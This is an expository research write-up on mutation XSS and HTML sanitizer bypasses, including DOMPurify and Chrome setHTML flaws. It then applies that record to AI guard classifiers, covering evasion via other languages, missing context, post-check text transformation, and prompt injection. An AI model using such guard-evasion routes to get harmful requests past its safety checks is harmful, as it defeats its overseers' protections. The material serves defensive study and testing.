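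Klein and Johns ran every fragment through 11 sanitizers written for JavaScript, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Java, which together had been downloaded more than a billion times. They tested each one with its default settings and, where possible, with permissive settings that accepted all the tags and attributes MutaGen used. They modified the sanitizers to record their parse trees, and loaded any output that still contained the test script into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, Safari's engine. Each browser parsed the output once as part of a document and once as a fragment, and the sanitizer failed if the script ran.

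Klein and Johns bypassed nine of the 11 sanitizers, six with default settings and three only with permissive settings. The permissive settings were unrealistically broad, but a bypass usually needed only one or two extra tags, and websites often allow extra tags. They counted 16 separate bypasses, excluding those for the two abandoned Caja-based sanitizers. The maintainers had fixed most of these by the time the paper came out.

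All 11 sanitizers also parsed some harmless input wrongly. Klein and Johns sorted the faults into five kinds, involving text-only elements, noscript, embedded formats, CDATA sections and badly closed comments. Every sanitizer had at least two of these kinds. The browsers also differed from each other. Across all the sanitized and unsanitized input in the test, 668,897 fragments ran their script in Chromium's fragment parsing mode, compared with 497,941 in Firefox's.

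### Measuring how closely two parsers agree

Klein and Johns also measured how similar each sanitizer's parse tree was to a browser's tree for the same unsanitized input. For each tree, they listed the path from the root to every end point, such as "the first piece of text in the first container". If $A$ is the set of paths in the sanitizer's tree and $B$ the set in the browser's tree, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}.$$

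The score is the number of paths the two trees share, divided by the number of distinct paths across both trees. Identical trees score 1, and trees with no paths in common score 0. If a sanitizer's tree has three paths, the browser's has four, and two of them match, the score is $2/(3+4-2) = 0.4$.

The table shows these scores for Chrome and how many of the 12 million fragments still ran a script in at least one browser after sanitization. Klein and Johns tested DOMPurify twice because on a server it relies on a separate parser, jsdom, and the version of jsdom affects the results.

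| Sanitizer | Language | Similarity to Chrome | Scripts run, default settings | Scripts run, permissive settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | Ruby | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | .NET | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 19 | JavaScript | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 22 | JavaScript | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | Java | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | PHP | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
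| JSoup | Java | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.50 | 5,354 | not tested |
| sanitize-html | JavaScript | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.36 | 4,971 | not tested |
| loofah | Ruby | 0.22 | 0 | not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | .NET | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

The two sanitizers with no bypass, sanitize-html and loofah, were among the least similar to Chrome in how they parsed HTML. The most similar, rgrove/sanitize, failed with permissive settings because it parsed noscript wrongly. A sanitizer with a high average similarity can still disagree with Chrome on rare inputs, and an attacker can choose those inputs. But low similarity did not in itself protect a sanitizer, since HtmlRuleSanitizer had the lowest score and failed thousands of times with default settings.

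The comparison is not entirely even. Klein and Johns could test loofah only with its default settings, and rgrove/sanitize had no failures with its defaults either. The sanitize-html result is better evidence because it had no failures with either configuration, but they did not enable a setting that its documentation warns against, so some of MutaGen's tags remained forbidden. The similarity scores come from deliberately awkward HTML, and the parsers would probably agree more often on ordinary pages.

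### Protection by encoding

Klein and Johns attributed the results instead to how the sanitizers serialized text. Only sanitize-html and loofah consistently encoded what they parsed as text, and neither removed existing encoding. All the others mishandled text in at least one configuration. A typical bypass required the sanitizer to parse markup as text and then return that text without encoding it.

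Encoding makes the first fault much less dangerous. If a sanitizer wrongly parses a tag as text but encodes its angle brackets, the browser will normally also display those characters as text. It may put them in a different part of the page, but it won't turn them back into a tag. The sanitizer therefore doesn't have to predict how the browser would have parsed the original input. According to Klein and Johns's analysis, encoding all text and attribute values would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses, even if every parsing fault had remained. After receiving their reports, the maintainers of rgrove/sanitize changed it to always encode text.

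A sanitizer with this protection can still be inaccurate. If it parses a permitted link as text, it will display the link's code to the reader, and if it puts an element in the wrong place, it may delete harmless content along with that element. For example, sanitize-html deleted the contents of multi-line text boxes, harmless or not, while DOMPurify encoded and kept them. Klein and Johns concluded that a server-side sanitizer cannot be both accurate and secure, because it lacks information about the browser and the page. A sanitizer built into the browser has that information.

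Encoding also has to survive later serialization, which it did not do in Hasegawa's case. In May 2025, the HTML Standard changed to prevent one way browsers could lose it. Bentkowski's *HTML spec change* (2025) reports that browsers must now encode angle brackets in attribute values when they serialize a page, and that Chrome adopted the rule in version 138. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) explains that a browser could otherwise mistake part of an attribute value for the start of a tag when it parsed the serialized page again. The developers tested the change on up to 10% of Chrome's stable-version users and saw no sign that it broke websites.

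Because sanitizers may still fail, Klein and Johns recommend a second defence, a content security policy, in which the site tells the browser which scripts it may run. A strict policy can stop an attacker's script even if the sanitizer fails to remove it, but many sites struggle to adopt one because their own code or third-party code depends on scripts it would block.

### Sanitizers that made harmless input dangerous

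In Klein and Johns's MutaGen test, 19,843 fragments ran no script in any browser when left unsanitized, but did after at least one sanitizer had processed them. A site would have been safer not sanitizing these fragments, which made up about 2% of all those that ran a script in any part of the test.

DOMPurify with jsdom 19 let a script through with default settings. The input contained an encoded image tag inside an SVG graphic, and DOMPurify correctly treated it as text, as a browser would. But another element later in the input caused jsdom to decode that text when it serialized the output. DOMPurify therefore returned a real image tag with a script attached, which the browser ran.

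Earlier filters had caused similar problems by editing pages. Heiderich and colleagues describe research on Internet Explorer 8's XSS filter, which changed parts of a page that matched suspicious patterns and could turn a harmless string into an attack. Similarly, Chrome's XSS Auditor removed one source of code from an embedded program, which activated a second, malicious source.

Jsdom's developers fixed the decoding fault in version 20, before Klein and Johns could report it. But installing a new version of DOMPurify did not update jsdom, and jsdom's developers had no reason to announce a parsing correction as a security fix. Klein and Johns searched for open-source projects that still used the vulnerable combination and found some at Mozilla and Grafana Labs, which have since fixed them.

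## Sanitizers that used the browser's own parser

DOMPurify, a JavaScript library from the security company Cure53, uses the browser's own parser when it runs in a visitor's browser. It needs a substitute parser, jsdom, only on a server. Using the browser's parser avoids the kind of mistake that Klein and Johns found in server-side sanitizers, because there is no separate copy of the parsing rules to get wrong. Attackers still found mutation XSS in DOMPurify, because a browser can build a different tree when it parses the same content a second time.

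### Why one parser can disagree with itself

A page typically uses DOMPurify in two lines of code. One line passes the untrusted HTML to DOMPurify and gets a cleaned string back. The other assigns that string to the innerHTML property of the element where the content should appear. In December 2025, Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, broke these two lines into six steps:

1. The page gives DOMPurify a string of HTML.
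2. The browser's parser turns the string into a tree, with no information about where the content will go.
3. DOMPurify goes through the tree and removes the elements and attributes that its settings do not allow.
4. The cleaned tree is serialized into a string.
5. The browser parses that string again, this time as the content of a particular element.
6. The browser inserts the new tree into the page.

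DOMPurify finishes by the end of step 4. The tree it checked in step 3 is then discarded, and the visitor gets a tree that no sanitizer has checked.

The parses in steps 2 and 5 can differ because HTML's rules depend on the surrounding element, called the context. For example, a browser turns `<td>Total</td>` into a table cell inside a table row, but inside an ordinary container, where a cell is not allowed, it ignores the tags and keeps only the word "Total". Most sanitizers parse their input as the body of a new, empty document, so they lose the cell if the content was meant for a table row. That error is harmless, but other contexts change whether the browser parses some characters as text or as markup.

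The process can be written compactly. Let $P(s, k)$ be the tree that the browser builds from a string $s$ in context $k$. Let $C$ be the cleaning step and $S$ serialization. With $k_0$ as the empty document and $k_1$ as the element where the content ends up, DOMPurify checks

$$t = C(P(s, k_0)),$$

but the visitor gets

$$t' = P(S(t), k_1).$$

$t'$ can differ from $t$ because $k_1$ has different parsing rules from $k_0$. The trees can also differ when the contexts are the same, because some trees, such as those with incorrectly nested tags, change when they are serialized and parsed again. The HTML specification warned about this before the term "mutation XSS" existed. W3C's *html5/spec Overview.html,1.4688,1.4689* (2011) shows that the specification's editors upgraded an existing note to a warning in February 2011.

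DOMPurify's developers added checks for content that was likely to change in the second parse. PortSwigger's *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS* describes a patch that looked for such content in a page's text but not in its comments, which left another bypass possible. According to Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026), later protections in DOMPurify and in browsers have made the library safe for now, but another bypass is still possible in principle.

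DOMPurify can also return the cleaned tree instead of a string. The page can then insert that tree directly, skipping steps 4 and 5. Searchlight Cyber reports that few sites use this option.

### Sanitized HTML in a new context

A DOMPurify flaw published in March 2026 shows how a change of context can undo sanitization. *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, calls the problem "re-contextualization". It affected sites that wrapped DOMPurify's output in a pair of tags and assigned the result to innerHTML.

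The danger came from elements such as iframe and noscript, whose contents a browser can parse as plain text. When DOMPurify checked the HTML, the attacker's text was inside a quoted attribute value, where it was inactive. Once the site placed the HTML inside one of these elements, the browser ignored the quotation marks and looked only for the element's closing tag. If the attribute value contained that tag, the element ended there, and the browser parsed the rest of the value as markup, which could include a script.

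Both parses followed the rules for their context. In their demonstration, the researchers ran DOMPurify on a server with jsdom, but jsdom parsed the input correctly. A browser parsing it in the same context would also have found a harmless attribute value.

Six of the ten surrounding elements in the demonstration were vulnerable. DOMPurify already had a text pattern meant to catch this kind of content in attribute values, but the pattern omitted five of the special elements, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), a related record. Fluid Attacks' *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*, the advisory from the company that reported the flaw, lists versions 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 as affected and 3.3.2 as fixed. It rates the severity medium, probably in part because a site was exposed only if it added one of these elements after sanitizing.

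A longer pattern protects against the elements it lists. The OSV entry also recommends changes to the site's code that do not depend on a list. It advises developers to avoid adding new tags around sanitized strings, to sanitize as close as possible to where the content will go, and, where they can, to create elements and text directly instead of assembling HTML strings.

### A change to how browsers write HTML

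The May 2025 change to the HTML Standard also reduced the risk by requiring browsers to encode angle brackets in attribute values when they write a tree as a string. Sanitizers that rely on the browser's serializer benefited without any change to their own code.

Parsing stayed the same. As Bentkowski explains, a browser gets the same attribute value from the encoded and unencoded forms, and scripts that read an attribute directly still receive the original characters. Only scripts that read part of the page as a string, for example through innerHTML, get a different result, and they might break if they search that string for an attribute's value. In Chrome's trial, the only sign of trouble was an automated test that compared the browser's output with a fixed string. One engineer in the discussion of Chromium's proposal warned that the trial could have missed problems in companies' internal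 applications, and asked for a way to turn the change off quickly. Firefox adopted the new rule in version 140, and Apple included it in the test version of Safari 26.

The rule would probably have prevented the re-contextualization attack if DOMPurify had been running in an up-to-date browser. The browser would have encoded the closing tag in the attribute value when it serialized the cleaned tree. Elements that contain only plain text do not decode such codes, so the surrounding element would not have ended early. In the OSV demonstration, the server's output still contained the closing tag unencoded.

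The new rule covers only attribute values. It does not stop trees from changing for other reasons, such as incorrectly nested tags, and Bentkowski says it prevents only some cases of mutation XSS.

### Parsing once with setHTML

Removing the second parse required a different kind of sanitizer. Braun, who works on browser security at Mozilla, had first wanted the browser's built-in sanitizer to take a string and return a cleaned string, as DOMPurify does, but that design would have kept both parses. A developer could have told the sanitizer where the content was going, so that the first parse used the right context, but could still have inserted the returned string somewhere else.

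Braun and the other designers therefore chose a function that returns nothing. A developer calls setHTML on the element where the content should appear, and the browser carries out three steps:

1. It parses the string, using that element as the context.
2. It removes whatever the settings do not allow, along with anything that could run a script.
3. It replaces the element's existing contents with the cleaned tree.

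In the notation above, the visitor gets $C(P(s, k_1))$, the tree that the browser checked. The browser never serializes this tree, so there is no second parse that could change it.

Using the right context also makes the result more accurate. For example, setHTML drops a table column tag if the destination is not a table, according to MDN's reference page *Element*. The destination can even determine whether plain text is dangerous. All text inside a script element is code, so cleaning the markup would not help. The draft *HTML Sanitizer API*, by Braun, Heiderich and colleagues, specifies that setHTML does nothing when called on a script element.

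Chrome released an earlier built-in sanitizer and then withdrew it, according to Chromium's notice for the new one. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced in February 2026 that Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardized version. Chrome 146 and Edge 146 also support it. Safari did not when web.dev published *New to the web platform in February* (2026).

setHTML is now part of the HTML Standard. Under the earlier draft, the browser builds the whole tree, cleans it and then inserts it. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion* instead has the browser sanitize the markup while parsing it, which also allows for content that arrives in pieces. Developers can choose which elements and attributes to allow, but no settings are supposed to let a script through setHTML, and WHATWG treats any that do as a bug.

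### Where a second interpretation can return

The protection lasts only while the page keeps the cleaned content as a tree. If a script reads the content as a string through innerHTML and the browser reparses it, mutation XSS becomes possible again. WHATWG therefore advises developers to treat such a string as untrusted and sanitize it again. A webmail program that sanitized incoming messages with setHTML but copied them into replies through innerHTML would reintroduce the double parse that Hasegawa described in 2007.

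A site can make this less likely with Trusted Types, a browser feature that controls which functions may turn strings into page content. Mozilla suggests a policy that allows setHTML and blocks the unsafe alternatives. Sites need separate protection against scripts that the server places in a page, because setHTML cleans only the strings that the page's code passes to it.

Another program may interpret the content after the browser inserts it. Many sites use a framework, a code library that searches the page for special attributes or expressions and acts on them. An attacker can sometimes supply markup that is harmless to the browser but causes the framework to run code. Security researchers call the framework code that makes this possible a script gadget. The built-in sanitizer cannot recognize every framework's instructions, so WHATWG advises developers to check the libraries they use.

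DOMPurify has an option that removes template expressions, which frameworks such as Vue 2 run as code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41239* (2026) records that, until version 3.4.0 in April 2026, the option worked when DOMPurify returned a string but not when it returned a tree. A site that chose the tree to avoid a second HTML parse could therefore still have been vulnerable when Vue processed the page.

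### Two flaws in Chrome 146

Chrome 146's version of setHTML had two flaws that let scripts through. Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber discovered one and worked out the other from a published change to Chrome's code. In both cases, the browser built the correct tree and inserted that same tree. Both flaws involved attribute values, which are strings that other parts of the browser interpret later.

#### A name compared as plain text

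SVG graphics can contain animations that change an attribute of another element over time. An animation could change the address of a harmless link so that it runs a script when the user clicks it. The sanitizer cannot determine which element an animation will finally apply to, so Braun and colleagues' draft forbids all animation of link addresses.

To apply this rule, Chrome checked whether the name of the attribute to be animated exactly matched either of two forbidden names. The SVG code that later ran the animation instead parsed the name into parts, and it could interpret a name that was not on the list as referring to the link's address. The sanitizer therefore left such an animation in place, and the SVG code ran it.

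This is a parser differential inside a single attribute value. The comparison and the SVG code agreed in many cases. Kues first tried changing capital letters and spacing, but the SVG code rejected those changes too. However, the two treated one kind of name differently, which was enough for a bypass.

Kues reported the flaw on 26 February 2026, and on 1 March Chrome's developers changed the check to interpret the name with the SVG code's own parser. They also planned to parse such names more strictly, so that fewer spellings would refer to the same attribute.

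#### An address that became valid after the check

Some web addresses contain a script for the browser to run instead of the location of a page. The sanitizer removes these addresses from links and forms. Chrome's check for them used the same address parser as the code that opens pages. If the parser rejected an address as invalid, the check classified it as not being a script address, and the sanitizer did not remove it.

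This was safe for ordinary links, because Chrome refuses to open an invalid address. But when a user submitted certain forms, Chrome parsed the form's address, added the form's data to it and serialized the result before opening it. For some invalid addresses, this produced a valid one that ran a script. The check was right about the original address, but Chrome opened a different one, much as in Hasegawa's Internet Explorer case.

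Kues noticed Chrome's fix for the SVG flaw two days after the developers made it. According to the description of the change, there was no need to parse the entire address. The new check looks only at the beginning of the address, which shows whether it is a script address, and no longer tests whether the rest is valid. It therefore removes some addresses that could never have run, which hardly affects users. The old check used more of the browser's parser but was less safe, because it treated invalid addresses as harmless.

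Both fixes reached users in Chrome 147 on 7 April 2026. Both attacks required the user to click, but the function was supposed to remove this kind of content regardless of its settings.

The draft specification by Braun and colleagues contains the same comparison with two fixed names, and its test for script addresses also returns "false" when the parser rejects an address. The flaws were therefore not simply departures from the specification. The safety of these rules depends on code elsewhere in the browser. The name comparison is safe only if the SVG code accepts no other form of those names, and the address test is safe only if nothing later makes a rejected address valid.

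### Same parser, same context, same tree

These cases distinguish three things a sanitizer and a browser can share. The table starts with two separate parsers, and each later row adds one shared element.

| What the check and the browser share | What this removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the HTML standard | Nothing by itself | One parser applies the rules wrongly or differently, as in the Typo3 sanitizer |
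| The parser | Differences between two implementations of the rules | The context changes between the parses, as in the 2026 DOMPurify flaw |
| The parser and the context | Differences caused by the surrounding element | The tree changes when the browser serializes it and parses it again |
| The parsed tree | All changes caused by a second HTML parse | The check applies a wrong rule, or other code reinterprets or rewrites a value, as in Chrome 146 |

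Sharing a parser helps only if both parses also receive the same information. The DOMPurify flaw could occur with identical parsers if a site put the cleaned string in a different context from the one it was cleaned for. A guard that shared its target's weights could have the same problem if it received less of the conversation than the target.

Sharing the context as well would have prevented that flaw, but the HTML would still be parsed, converted to a string, and parsed again. The 2025 change to the HTML Standard made this process safer by preserving the boundary around attribute values, though it could not guarantee that every tree would stay the same after serialization and reparsing.

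The page can avoid a second HTML parse only if the sanitizer gives it the cleaned tree, which DOMPurify can do as an option. Because DOMPurify parses without the final context, the page may lose a table cell, but the browser will not turn text in the tree into new tags when the page inserts it. setHTML shares the tree and also parses in the right context, so it avoids both the security problem and most of the damage to harmless content.

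Sharing a tree with the browser ensures only that the sanitizer interprets the HTML as the browser does. Attribute names and web addresses inside the tree are still strings with their own parsing rules, and the sanitizer has to interpret them as the SVG or form code later will. Chrome repaired its check of attribute names by using the later code's parser. For addresses, the check stopped trying to predict whether the browser would open them and removed every one that started like a script address.

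## What the HTML record predicts for guard classifiers

HTML sanitizers failed to protect browsers under four conditions: the sanitizer and the browser each interpreted the same input, the browser accepted malformed input, the meaning of markup depended on its context, and text could change after the check. The same conditions hold for many guards and the models they protect, so guards should fail in similar places. The comparison is weaker in some respects, mainly because ordinary language has no parsing standard and nothing in a prompt reliably makes text inactive.

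### The four conditions in a guarded model

Most guards are separate models from their targets, with their own tokenizers and training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes an open guard that classifies a user's prompt before the target receives it. Mozilla.ai's page *Jasper* describes prompt-injection detectors that can use either a German-language encoder, which is the default, or an English one. A multilingual assistant behind either of them will get some messages outside its guard's language. This separation would not exist if one network did both jobs in a single pass, and it would do no harm if the guard and target always understood the same texts.

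The HTML specification lets a browser stop at a parsing error, but according to *The HTML parser*, no browser does. People also make sense of faulty text. Ali and Smith describe a 2022 malware campaign in which the name of an embedded file read as part of a PDF reader's security prompt. The combined sentence was ungrammatical, but a user who mentally corrected it would conclude that someone had verified the file.

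Language models tend to answer misspelt or garbled requests much as they would answer correct ones, which developers want because users make mistakes. Guard classifiers may handle such requests less well. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that a small classifier's scores collapsed on altered harmful prompts that larger language models still rated as harmful. The classifier may have misread those prompts, or read them correctly and misjudged them. The parallel with browsers would not hold if targets rejected malformed text, or if guards handled it as well as targets do.

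Context matters even more in conversation than in HTML. The meaning of "yes" depends on the previous question, but the *Jasper* detectors accept only a user's prompt, not a whole conversation. Even two systems that parse a message identically can treat it differently if one ignores part of it. In a GitLab case that Ali and Smith describe, a server in front of the application ignored a field that changed the type of the request, while the application acted on it. Comparing parse trees would not have revealed the fault. This difference between guard and target would disappear if the application gave the guard everything the target receives and the guard used it equally well.

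Text can also change between the guard and the target. An application may translate a message, summarize a long document, cut off old turns or insert the text into a template. Tool calls pass through even more software. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces a call from the model that writes it to the program that runs it. The provider's server, gateways, software libraries and a guard may each parse it on the way. An application could remove this condition by giving the guard the exact text that the target or tool will receive.

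### Language has no parsing standard

When a sanitizer and a browser parse the same HTML differently, an engineer can usually check the HTML Standard to see which one is wrong and fix it. No comparable standard defines what an English sentence means, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a message is a joke or a threat without either having made a mistake.

Research in language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and the code that accepts them as the parser for that language. The call for papers for the 2026 LangSec workshop equates ambiguity in a specification with insecurity (LangSec, 2026). By that standard, no parser could make open conversation secure.

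One LangSec remedy, proposed by Sassaman and colleagues, is to restrict input to simple formats. *CBCL* (2026), a design by Hugo O'Connor, applies this remedy to messages between AI agents. Agents that exchange orders or invoices could work within such limits, but a public assistant would lose most of its value if it imposed them on its users.

A model may also understand a request only partly, for example by identifying its topic but missing a negation or a quantity, whereas a parser either creates a link or doesn't. Tests of guards therefore produce rates, and a few exceptions don't necessarily refute a prediction about rates.

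The rates can vary widely between studies. Pinneri and Louizos found guards sensitive to paraphrase, but *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found only small effects from rewording instructions in English. No general-purpose model acting as a guard exceeded its control rate of verdict changes by more than 1.4 percentage points, and the two specialised guards that reacted to rewording exceeded theirs by 1.8 and 3.5 points. The two studies tested different guards on different material, so both results may be right.

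### Targets can refuse

Unlike a browser, a target may recognize a harmful request that the guard missed and decline to answer. If $m$ is the share of harmful requests that the guard misses and $c$ is the share of those that the target then answers, the share that ends in a harmful answer is

$$h = m \times c.$$

In the earlier worked example, the guard missed 300 of the 900 harmful requests that the target understood. If the target refused 80% of those 300, it would answer 60.

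An operator cannot estimate $c$ from the target's refusals on ordinary harmful requests, because the messages that get past a guard are often unusual and the target's safety training may have covered them poorly too. Refusals can also hide a gap. If the target refuses everything its guard misreads, the operator will see no incidents until a more compliant target replaces it. Tests should therefore record the guard's misses and the target's answers separately.

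### No part of a prompt is reliably inert

Encoding kept browsers safe even when a sanitizer had parsed the input wrongly. Databases have a similar protection against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. A parameterised query defines the command before adding the user's text, so the database cannot execute that text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompts, unlike SQL queries, have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A language model simply predicts the next token from all the text so far. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a database's parser separate code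 from data and which natural language lacks.

Developers mark untrusted text with labels and delimiters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends the practice but warns that it does not create a hard security boundary. Rashidi (2026) tested four models in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* and found that HTML encoding gives only partial protection in prompts. Encoding can disable some of the markers that separate the parts of a prompt, but an instruction in plain words contains nothing to encode.

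Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the problem in mathematical terms. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embeddings for the developer's instructions and for untrusted text. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess which of the two sources it came from. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

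$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect observer would guess wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, because a common word has the same embedding wherever it appears. Deeper in the network, each representation also reflects the surrounding text, and the two sources might be much easier to tell apart. Pant and colleagues' proof assumes that the sources still overlap there, which is the assumption that matters most in practice. The proof rules out only a guarantee of perfect protection and doesn't estimate how often a model will confuse the two.

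The proof does not cover some designs. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, or its architecture could block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. A separate program could also decide which tools the model may use. The *Lifecycle* survey lists non-executable data blocks as a research direction. If such a block worked reliably, prompts would have a counterpart to HTML encoding.

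Even that would help only against instructions hidden in material the target should treat as data, such as documents and web pages. It would not help with a user who openly asks for something harmful, because the target is supposed to act on the user's message. The application cannot make that message inert, so someone or something still has to judge it.

### Earlier comparisons with parsers and filters

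Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares AI systems with the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could imitate the tones. AT&T could make the tones more complicated or try to keep them secret, but neither would remove the weakness. It remained until a redesigned system, which became standard in the 1980s, sent the commands on a separate channel.

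von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, apply the LangSec approach to two uses of language models, producing data in a fixed format and calling tools. They knew of only one earlier study that had analysed language models from this perspective. Their subject is the software that processes a model's output, and they do not discuss guard classifiers.

The 2026 LangSec workshop included a panel on whether the field could help AI, and a study by Applegate and Kellas of pickle, a Python format that developers often use to save machine-learning models. They found 14 new differences between Python's three implementations of the format. Four of these could be used to get past security scanners such as those on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The scanner and the program that loads the file are both ordinary software, so this is a conventional parser differential.

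Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz studied a situation closer to that of a guard classifier. They found that a guard could approve one interpretation of a tool call while the program behind it ran another, because the two parsed the call's JSON (a text format for structured data) differently. But their guards checked structured calls, and JSON has a specification, even if it leaves some choices open.

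Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* offers the closest comparison for guards that judge ordinary language. It compares them to web application firewalls, which screen traffic for known attacks but cannot make an insecure application secure. It also warns that a small guard may fail to interpret text that the larger model behind it can, while a guard as powerful as that model would make every request slower and more expensive.

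### Six predictions

The predictions below follow from the four conditions, adjusted for the differences between language and HTML. Each identifies a place to test or strengthen a guard, and any of them could be wrong.

1. **A guard's misses will cluster in text that the target understands better than the guard does.** LangSec blames much XSS on developers who checked HTML with pattern-matching tools too simple for its grammar, and a small guard in front of a large model may be in a similar position. Theory gives some support. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that uses far less computation than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not how often ordinary guards fail. Language is an obvious place to look, because in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent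 Guards* every guard that reacted to changes in wording reacted more strongly to translation. The prediction would be wrong if guards missed harmful requests that they understood about as often as those that they did not.

2. **The gap will widen as targets get better at reading damaged or unusual text, unless guards improve too.** Suppose an operator replaces the target in the worked example with one that understands 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests instead of 900. The guard understands none of the additional 80 and flags 10% of them. It now misses 372 requests that the target can act on, up from 300. The guard's score on the full 1,000 stays the same, because it gives the same verdicts as before, so a benchmark that tests the guard alone would not detect the change. Guards can keep up if their developers train them for it, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists non-English prompts and altered text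 as part of its guard's task. To test the prediction, a researcher could pair one unchanged guard with a series of increasingly capable targets. A constant or shrinking number of dangerous gaps would count against it.

3. **A guard that receives less context than the target will make more errors, even if the two have equal ability.** DOMPurify's 2026 flaw could occur even with identical parsers, because the surrounding element changed. A fair test would run one model as the guard twice, with the full context and with a shortened version, so that any difference came from the context. It should count false alarms as well as misses. Similar error rates in both runs would count against the prediction. So would a higher rate with the full context, which could happen if the additional text distracted the guard.

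4. **If software transforms text after the check, harmful meaning that appears in the new version will escape the guard.** The places to examine are translation, summarizing, shortening, template assembly and the parsing of tool calls. An operator can run the guard on the text before and after each of these steps and compare the verdicts. The prediction would fail if the guard almost never flagged a final version after passing the original. A second check on the final text is the simplest defence, but it cannot cover changes that the target makes as it works, such as translating a passage for itself.

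5. **Fixes for individual cases will leave room for similar failures, while changes to the interface will last longer.** Browser filters needed new rules for each kind of rewriting, whereas setHTML removed the second parse. SQL injection followed a similar course. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because developers adopted better defaults and methods. The article warns against blocking known phrases in prompts, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. It favours limits that do not depend on a language model, such as giving a model that processes a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. Narisetty and colleagues sum up the older cases as "detection lost and structure won".

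The prediction is less certain for guards than for web filters. A new filter rule covers only what its author wrote, but a guard trained on one failure may learn to catch related ones. The prediction would be wrong if guards retrained on individual failures kept catching new variants for as long as redesigned systems resisted them.

6. **A guard that uses the same object as the target, in the same pass, will avoid reading errors but not judgement errors.** Chrome 146's sanitizer checked the tree that the browser displayed and still applied two inadequate rules. In their tests on tool calls, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz parsed each call once, kept only the approved fields and gave the result directly to the program that ran the tool. This stopped all 7,412 of their test inputs. Checking a call and then forwarding its original text was not enough against an attacker who knew the defence.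 They assumed that the guard always applied its policy correctly, so their result supports only the part of the prediction about reading errors.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a probe that uses the target's own activations. The prediction would be wrong if such a probe misread as many texts as a separate guard of similar quality, or if sharing the target's activations eliminated bad judgements as well as misreadings.

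## Languages the model understands better than its guard

Large language models learn many languages in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text from very large collections. A guard may start from a smaller model with similar pretraining, but it learns what to block from labelled examples, which are often in English. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compares the training data of several guards. WildGuard's training set has 86,800 examples and Aegis 2.0's has 30,000, all in English.

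A guard trained this way can misinterpret a Swahili message, or interpret it correctly but classify it wrongly. Most tests count wrong verdicts without separating these two causes.

### How much guards lose outside English

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2024 benchmark that had already found existing guards ineffective against toxic text in several languages. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, later tested individual guards by using Google Translate to turn English prompts into nine languages of Southeast Asia and its neighbours, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Chinese. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 58.8% of the harmful prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation service dropped further, from 59.7% to 29.4%. The smallest Llama Guard caught about 45% both in English and in the other languages.

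Llama Guard 3 errs towards letting harmful prompts through in other languages too. In the tests for *SingGuard* (2026), about 95% of the multilingual prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged were harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 29% in another. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, finds that every family of guards scored best in English, and calls English results a "deceptive ceiling".

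All these tests translate the harmful text itself or collect different text in each language. A translation can soften or garble a threat, so a guard may miss the translated version because it is less harmful.

### The same tool call with the request in another language

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, an October 2026 study by Hasan Demirkiran and Jens Ernstberger, avoids that problem. It tests guards for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program or a bank's software. The guard checks each call before it runs. The study uses 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe. Each step consists of the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and its proposed next tool call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

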